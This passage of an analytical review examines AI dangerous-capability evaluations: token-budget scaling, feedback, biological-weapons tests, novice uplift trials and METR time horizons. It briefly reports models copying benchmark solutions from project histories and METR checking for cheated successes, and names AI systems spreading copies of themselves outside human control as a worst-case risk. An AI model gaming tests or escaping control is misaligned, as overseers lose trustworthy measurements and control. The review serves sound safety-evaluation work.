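In the example this is (60 − 40) / 0.301, or about 66 points per tenfold increase, far above the 1-point threshold for counting a curve as still improving. A single success in the second half of the budget has such a large effect here because there are only five attempts. The real data has a milder version of this problem. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks in this experiment, which gives 60 attempts per model in each feedback condition, so one late success is enough to produce growth of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, it takes two late successes to cross the 1-point threshold.

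The method has two other limits. Each attempt keeps its best score so far, so the curve can never fall and cannot show the harm that some studies find from longer reasoning. The scores for every budget also come from the same long run. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability, points out that this is equivalent to separate runs at each budget only if a model behaves the same whatever budget it is told it has. A model told it had 1 million tokens might work faster and score higher at 1 million than the curve shows. The gain from a larger budget would then be smaller than it appears.

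### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The usual budget took some effort to work out, because 42 of the 61 published sources of benchmark results that McFadyen and colleagues looked at gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they used their own runs to convert limits on time or turns into tokens. The last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the usual budget and the cap.

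| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains are uncertain. Each is an average over six models, with a margin of 10 or 11 points either way. On FrontierMath, one problem is worth 8.3 points, so the whole gain is between one and two extra problems. Some of the problems may also have been faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. However, there is other evidence that models use up small budgets on mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath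 Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly exceeded the old one.

Scores on TerminalBench rose more per tenfold increase in budget than scores on HLE did, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The total gain in points was small, but the upper end of TerminalBench's usual budget is already close to the cap.

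This also explains most of an apparent conflict with AISI's July post about the same research, which reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues started counting at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of the improvement had happened.

The units also differ. AISI's corresponding figure for mathematics and academic questions, about 22%, must be a relative increase, because neither FrontierMath nor HLE gained as much as 12 points over the ranges in the table. This is consistent with FrontierMath's average score, which rose from about 51% at 1 million tokens to 62.5% at the cap, a relative increase of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, it corresponds to roughly 13 points. The Decoder reported it as success rates rising "by up to 25 percent", which a reader could easily take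 for 25 points.

The more useful starting point depends on the limit an evaluator would otherwise have set. TerminalBench's own limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit, so an evaluator who kept the standard limits would stop most tasks much earlier and miss much more than one point.

SWE-Bench Pro scores barely rise between 16 million and 30 million tokens, but this may be partly because the benchmark is flawed. When OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks in July 2026, an automated review found 200 of them broken and human reviewers found 249. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, whatever its token budget, and the six models averaged 67% at the cap. OpenAI also reports a pass rate of 80.3% for newer models, so 70% is not a strict ceiling, but some of those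 passes may not reflect skill. The Decoder notes that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger token budget did not help. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and using hundreds of times as many tokens added only a third of a point.

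### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher than an older one by solving tasks the older one could not, by solving the same tasks more often, or by using fewer tokens and so finishing before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts solve it. For tasks within reach, reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a success takes.

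They then estimated how each measure changed with release date. The table shows their results as the difference between the oldest and newest of the six models on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| HLE | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
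| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Reach grew on every benchmark, and on FrontierMath and TerminalBench it grew most on the harder tasks. The efficiency figures are harder to interpret because newer models take on harder tasks, which use more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns about the same confusion in the wider debate, since spending per task can rise when models attempt bigger tasks, without rising relative to what a person would cost. To control for task difficulty, McFadyen and colleagues compared only tasks that every model could solve, and the efficiency gains on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench remained.

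Reach, the range of tasks a model can complete at all, matters most in a test meant to rule out danger. Two models could each succeed in 40% of attempts across ten dangerous tasks. The first always completes four of the tasks and never completes the other six. The second completes eight of them half the time. Someone who can retry easily and recognise a success could complete twice as many of the tasks with the second model. More attempts or tokens can make up for poor reliability or efficiency, but not for a lack of reach.

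The two-success rule suits a study of trends because it filters out flukes, but it is too strict for ruling out danger. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 74% chance of succeeding fewer than twice in ten attempts, in which case the analysis would treat the task as beyond the model's ability. A safety evaluator would want to examine even a single success.

Evaluators would like to use short runs to predict what a model can do with more inference compute. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart with only 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation takes five runs at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would complete. Short runs may therefore show that a model is better than its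 predecessor without showing whether it can now do the specific task an evaluator is worried about. AISI reports that newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Once models had begun to succeed, newer ones also gained more from each extra token on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an August 2026 analysis from an AI safety research group, found no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget kept growing. So AISI's finding that newer models benefit more from large budgets holds for some kinds of task but may not for others.

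### Being told when an answer is right

Feedback helped most on HLE, where the share of attempts containing a correct answer rose by 25.2 points between a model's first submission and its last when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. The gains with and without feedback were closer on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 and 12.7 points), TerminalBench (12.4 and 8.4), HealthBench (15.7 and 12.7) and FrontierMath (7.5 and 5.3). Feedback had a statistically clear effect on whether an attempt eventually succeeded only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro.

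Without feedback on whether an answer was correct, models mostly stopped trying new answers. On HLE, 98% of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 2% ran out of tokens, so a larger token budget could hardly have helped. When models were told an answer was wrong, they went on to try others, and on HLE most of the benefit came within about 13 submissions.

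Models received feedback on whether each answer was correct in half of the attempts. Real users would not usually have this feedback, so the results could exaggerate what they would gain from extra compute. The attempts without feedback partly test this. On FrontierMath, the gain beyond the usual budget was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. On the two software benchmarks, it was also about the same either way. On HLE, it fell from 15.5 points with feedback to 8.3 without, so exaggeration is a real concern there. Feedback may also have let models find some HLE answers by elimination. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this, but elimination can also work on other questions with only a few plausible answers.

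However, "no feedback" is a slightly misleading name for the second condition. The model didn't get the grader's verdict, but on the three benchmarks with tools it could still run its program, read the error messages and check its calculations. A hacker or programmer gets at least that much information from the work itself, so the objection is weak for such tasks. HLE and HealthBench offered no tools, so they come closest to tasks on which a model has nothing to check its answer against.

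### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can use 10 million tokens for one long attempt or for ten attempts of 1 million tokens each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing the same runs, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short attempts solved it.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
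| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Short attempts do much better on tasks where the model only has to write an answer. On tasks where it has to build something step by step, they catch up only near the cap, when each attempt is long enough to finish the task. Jorgensen and colleagues' explanation is that successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail on a task that takes about 3 million. The curve for a whole benchmark is smooth because it combines many tasks that need different numbers of tokens.

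Ten short attempts on HLE probably used more of the nominal token budget than one long attempt did, because most long attempts without feedback ended in repetition with tokens left over. This may explain part of the short attempts' advantage.

Newer models gained less from being restarted. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. But the best number of attempts can lie in between. *When Agents Slow Down* describes a test on a packing puzzle in which an agent had 100 million tokens in total. Splitting them into three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to expected win rates of about 82% and 89%. A safety test that divides its token budget in only one way can therefore underestimate a model even when the budget is large.

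### Crediting the best submission

All these figures count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. This may overstate the models' performance, because a person without an answer key would not know which submission to pick. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on the attempts without feedback by scoring only the first or the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct solution kept it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes the same weakness in mathematics, where an agent may have a correct proof in memory and submit a flawed revision of it.

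How much this matters for safety depends on whether the user can tell which answer is correct. A hacker can try every candidate and see which one works, so evaluations of cyber tasks should count the best submission. Someone with ten different answers to a question about laboratory technique, only one of them correct, may have to try them all to find it. Automatic selection helps up to a point. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. But Brown and colleagues (2024), whom METR quotes, found that voting among answers and scoring them with a trained model both stopped improving after several hundred samples.

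On HealthBench, grading errors can also inflate the benefit of ten attempts. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and its scores typically differed by about 0.24 from those of two stronger models, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that this does not explain the benefit, because the grader was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. Such errors can cancel out in an average, but taking the best of ten attempts favors scores that are too high. With errors of that size, an answer that deserves 0.20 has about a 23% chance of wrongly reaching the 0.38 pass mark used in this analysis. If the errors were independent, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one of ten such answers passed. The real errors clustered on particular questions, so the inflation must be smaller than that, but some of the 28-point gain from ten attempts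 on HealthBench probably comes from grading errors. The same problem hardly arises on HLE, where the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

### Tasks with slow or no feedback

AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, and less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. If so, the cyber results would not carry over to some other dangers that worry evaluators. For example, a model planning laboratory work with a pathogen cannot quickly find out which version of a procedure works, because somebody has to carry out each one and the result may take days or weeks. On such a task, a modest token budget might reveal nearly everything the model can do.

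The five benchmarks offer only limited support for this. HealthBench fits the idea, but it differs from the software tests in subject, tools and grading as well as feedback. McFadyen and colleagues say its flat curve might come from missing medical knowledge, the grader or their own setup. HLE fits less well. The models had no tools and were not told whether their answers were right, yet they gained 8 points from a larger budget. Some of that gain comes from the rule of crediting the best submission.

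A dangerous project also usually combines tasks that extra inference compute helps with and tasks that it doesn't. A model might design a molecule with software that scores each version in seconds, then depend on a person for the slow laboratory steps. More inference compute could help a great deal with the design but very little with the laboratory work. Training could also change where extra compute helps, since a model that became better at spotting its own errors would need less outside help.

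A more direct test would keep the task the same and change only how soon and how accurately a model learns the result. McFadyen and colleagues did this only for an immediate, correct verdict versus no verdict. Nobody has yet published such a test for a dangerous task with verdicts that are late or sometimes wrong.

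## Biological-weapons tests and the problem of saturated scores

Feedback in biology is slow, and evaluators cannot ethically test whether a model helps strangers make a pathogen by letting them try. Instead, they use stand-ins, such as written questions about laboratory work, and infer the danger from the results. This inference worked while models scored badly, but it works much less well now.

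### Why a pass proves little

Someone who can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can presumably also answer hard questions about ordinary virology. If so, a model that cannot answer those questions cannot give this guidance either, and the evaluator can rule out this risk. A test used this way is a *rule-out test*. Passing the test does not show that a model can give this guidance, because a model could know every answer and still be a poor guide to months of practical work.

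How much a pass should worry an evaluator depends on how many harmless models also pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that any dangerous model would pass. If a share q of harmless models would pass too, then after a pass

P(dangerous) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × q)

A pass raises the chance of danger to 36% if q is 20%, but only to 10.5%, barely above where it started, if q is 95%. A fail would lower it to zero in either case, but fails are rare when nearly every new model passes. The test is then saturated for this purpose, even if scores are well below 100%.

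A failing score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model refused to answer. Anthropic therefore runs several of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of each model, which lacks the usual training to refuse but still sometimes does.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and many include images, but they leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats the VCT as a measure of practical knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

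Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 43.8%, beating 94% of the experts. The later models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 48.3% and 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an independent summary of Anthropic's safety results for Mythos Preview. Each expert answered only a subset of the questions, so the comparison with models is not exact, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

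Anthropic uses the experts' average on the VCT as its threshold for a notable result. A leading model that scores 58% still has plenty of room to improve, but it passed that threshold long ago, so the test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

The VCT no longer separates the newest models very well either. Anthropic recently updated its version to support the settings that control how much newer models think. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so the order reversed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

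### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that includes tighter security against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with weapons. Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out the need for these protections, as it had with earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them.

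The evidence included a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* reports that Opus 4 improved their performance by a factor of 2.53 and describes this as enough to trigger the protections. That makes the result sound more conclusive than it was. A better plan shows that the model helps with planning, but not that the plan would work. The result was still enough because Anthropic had put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe.

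OpenAI took the same approach two months later. *ChatGPT agent*, its safety document for a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, reports no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still applied the safeguards for its "High" capability level. Both decisions are among the precautionary ones that Bengio and colleagues describe.

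A precaution of this kind protects the public without establishing whether the model has crossed the threshold, and it gives the developer less reason to find out. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published document describing the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic explains that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model could give novices significant help.

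### What the 2026 system cards rely on

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

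The card reports these automated biology results for Mythos 5.1:

| Test | Threshold | Mark for a notable result | Result | Token budget in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | CB-1 | 0.221 | 0.58 | not given |
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | not given |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | CB-1 | all criteria met for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 | not given |
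| Designing and predicting RNA sequences | CB-2 | above the 75th percentile of human participants | passed | 1 million |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will form | CB-2 | better than a specialised protein model | passed | 2 million |

The only test that Mythos 5.1 did not pass is the one on DNA orders. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the results show whether a design would work in reality, not because the scores are saturated. The automatic grading can reject valid approaches and accept useless ones, so a fail would not rule out that a model has the capability being tested.

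Anthropic describes both CB-2 tests as "necessary but insufficient" early indicators, meaning that failing them would rule out CB-2 but passing them does not establish it. Mythos 5.1 passed both, so they cannot rule out CB-2 either. The RNA test still has a higher threshold, an average score above that of the best of 57 human participants. So far, only individual runs have exceeded that participant's score.

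Anthropic calls its automated tests of AI research "saturated" and did not run them for Mythos 5.1. In biology, it still runs tests that its models pass, but relies mainly on human judgment for its decision. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. They found few new ideas and too much optimism in its answers. The model also made errors of scale and presented guesses as firm figures.

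In another, less reassuring exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If a model can help non-specialists match specialists in a defensive task, some of the benefit may carry over to harmful ones. The specialists did, however, notice a trade-off that the model had missed.

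*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises how much that conclusion depends on a few people. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the help with chemical weapons. Two of them judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the biological evidence, although METR had assessed the same model's ability to do AI research.

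Anthropic has reached the same verdict on newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model above CB-1 and below CB-2. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran a larger planning exercise in which 13 of 16 participants on one task and 14 of 16 on another said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the decision but asks what result would have led to a different one, and doubts that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance. This is a serious weakness, since a written test at least has a pass mark that the developer chose before seeing the score.

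OpenAI also distinguishes two levels, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates that model Critical for cyberattacks. Notebookcheck reports that it remains at High in biology and chemistry, the level OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent more than a year earlier. Capabilities can change a lot in that time without changing the level.

Once developers assume a model could help with biological weapons, the strength of its safeguards matters more. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best-performing models refuse over 90%.

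For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, published in November 2025, Google DeepMind started from scenarios and used expert surveys, past cases and published research to work out how a model could add to severe harm. It called the resulting estimates highly uncertain. A later version of its safety framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds "tracked" levels, which prompt assessment and protective measures before a model reaches a critical level.

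There is a good case for such intermediate levels. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that biological harm requires materials, equipment and physical work, so risk is more likely to grow gradually than to appear at a single threshold. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes defining the levels by the practical bottlenecks that a model removes. Evaluators would still have to measure those bottlenecks, and written questions do this poorly.

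### Novices with and without AI

Controlled trials measure how much better people do with a model, which is closer to the actual worry. Two trials published in February 2026 reached very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done entirely at a computer. Novices answered questions and wrote code, some with access to language models and some with only the ordinary internet. Their average scores, as proportions of the maximum, were:

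| Test | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.277 | 0.051 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.104 |
| A biology coding task | 0.778 | 0.167 |

On the VCT, the novices with AI scored above the experts' average of 22.1%. Across all the tests, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The headline claim that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate treats an odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies.

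*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, after being randomly assigned to use either language models or only the internet. In up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together modelled a longer virology procedure. The researchers preregistered the trial and fixed their analysis plan before they learned which group was which. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

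AI made no clear difference to whether people completed the core of the procedure. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five without (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

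This does not show that AI was useless in the laboratory, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have detected a significant difference only about one time in five. The pooled estimate is more informative. It is consistent with a moderate benefit, but it is much smaller than the gain on written tests.

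Differences between users probably explain part of the gap. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others kept them in their later work. A wrong answer on a written test loses one mark, but one uncorrected mistake in a laboratory procedure can ruin every later step, and a novice may not notice it for days.

The laboratory result is also old, since the trial used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released several generations of models with much more training on long tasks. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and months to analyze cannot keep up when Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Written tests are quick enough to run on every release, which helps explain why developers keep them.

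### Knowledge, planning and reinforcement learning

One explanation for the gap is that written tests mostly measure knowledge from pretraining and miss the planning and troubleshooting that RL improves. Some evidence fits this explanation. A VCT question needs only one answer, so a model doesn't have to keep to a plan for weeks or revise it when a step fails. Extra inference compute also did little to improve written medical answers on HealthBench, which might happen if models were limited by missing knowledge. OpenAI describes its RL as teaching models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, which sounds more like troubleshooting than recall. Mythos 5.1 also did very well at designing RNA sequences, a task with the kind of numerical score that RL can reward.

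But the VCT asks about troubleshooting, so it tests reasoning to some extent as well as memory. OpenAI's o3, which shares a base model with GPT-4o, scored about twice the experts' average. Comparing the two models on the VCT with equal token budgets would help show how much the later training contributed.

The specialists' reports are a bigger problem for this explanation. They found Mythos 5.1 weakest at planning and judgement, so its written scores currently seem to overstate its practical help. RL may have improved these skills, but not enough to put them ahead of the model's knowledge. METR found a similar pattern in AI research, where Mythos 5.1 was strongest on tasks with clear measures of success and below expert level on those that needed judgement.

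Scores on written tests and planning can also improve together. In a trial described in *Section 2*, people used different models to write virology protocols, and graders counted the critical failures. The average fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, while the VCT score rose by nine points. Progress on this measure is uneven, though, since the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than Opus 4.6.

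These comparisons are all between finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of RL. The evidence that written scores are a poor guide to practical help is fairly good, but the evidence on whether RL is widening the gap is much weaker. Testing checkpoints from one RL run on both the VCT and a planning task would be a more direct way to find out.

### The budgets behind the scores

Anthropic publishes token budgets for its CB-2 tests but not for the VCT or its other CB-1 tests. This omission matters little for tests the model has already passed, since a larger budget could only raise the score further above the threshold. Budgets matter much more when a developer relies on a model's failure to do something.

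On the RNA task, human participants could work for two to three hours. Each model run had one million tokens and two hours of tool use. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* values a million tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those prices, the human's time costs 6 to 15 times as much as the model's tokens. The review itself estimates a 2- to 10-fold difference in resources, and it asks Anthropic to raise the budget or show how scores change as the budget changes.

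Anthropic's results give some reason to think a better-equipped model would perform better. In another version of the task, Mythos 5.1 had two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, and it improved on every measure. Because the budget and the supporting material changed together, the extra tokens may not have caused the improvement.

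For the open-ended work that decides CB-2, Anthropic found that better prompts and tools partly fixed the model's failures, but gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. This is evidence that under-testing alone does not explain the failures. The card has no capability curve for that work, so it does not show how much a larger token budget would help.

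## METR's time horizon and the shortage of long tasks

Benchmarks for software and research work have saturated as well. METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid this problem. It puts every model on a single scale, the length of task the model can complete, and METR can add longer tasks as models improve. Length matters for safety because the worst things an AI system could do alone, such as developing a weapon or spreading copies of itself outside human control, would take many steps. But the scale works only while it includes long tasks that models still fail, and METR is running short of them.

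### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

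METR first timed people on the tasks. Most were contractors, with about five years' relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

Each model then attempted every task about eight times, using software that gave it tools. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it set a cut-off based on human performance.

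The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has β = 1 and a 50% horizon of h = 2 hours, although the test has no two-hour tasks. Suppose a newer model also succeeds in 80% of its attempts at the half-hour tasks, but in 50% of its attempts at the eight-hour ones. Its curve has h = 8 hours and β = 0.5, so the 50% horizon has quadrupled while the 80% horizon is still half an hour.

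A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, so it is not 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

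METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task on METR's scale might take someone who knows the project 20 minutes.

The method originally assumed that the token limit didn't affect the result. According to METR's review of capability metrics, Kwa and colleagues set limits high enough for success rates to level off. At that point, the horizon depends on the model and not on the token budget. The assumption was reasonable for older models, but AISI's cyber horizons show that it can fail for newer ones. METR accepts that the score at the plateau is undefined if success rates never level off. It now checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens and whether any successes came from cheating.

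### Running out of long tasks

In the 2025 results, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a plausible range of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take about a working day or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the new version as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

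In the two-point example, suppose a stronger model succeeds on 90% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 80% at eight-hour tasks. Its fitted horizon is about 915 hours, more than five months of full-time work, although the longest task in the test takes eight hours. If the model then improves to 95% on the half-hour tasks and stays at 80% on the eight-hour tasks, its horizon falls to about 94 hours. The better score on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a much shorter task length.

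This also happens with real data, though the effect is smaller. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few long tasks can matter even more. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the excluded tasks included a few machine-learning research tasks on which it had done unusually well. The published confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction, account for this kind of luck.

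They leave out the uncertainty in the human times, which is large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore probably overestimated, and METR's rough correction would cut the top horizons by about 30%. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR also ignores the people who tried a task and failed, and finds that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. One correction lowers horizons and the other raises them, and nobody knows their sizes well enough to say which is larger.

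ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. This helps forecasters, but it is of limited use to a developer deciding whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold.

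The trend in time horizons is also hard to interpret, because the difficulty of tasks for AI does not rise evenly with their length for people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast doubling may therefore partly reflect models moving through the range where difficulty hardly changes.

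Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to be timed on them. Two successful attempts at each of 40 week-long tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human work in the entire original study. At $150 an hour, that would cost $480,000. Only about half of the original attempts at the sets of longer tasks succeeded, so failed attempts could nearly double the cost. Collecting the results would also take months, and by then a newer model might have passed the tasks.

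### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, which use new tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, along with some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

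The update's full title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". One reason is the length of the tasks. Another is that human time is no longer a useful measure once models outperform the people they are compared with. METR also wants to measure the parts of AI research that require judgement, and no program can score those.

Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

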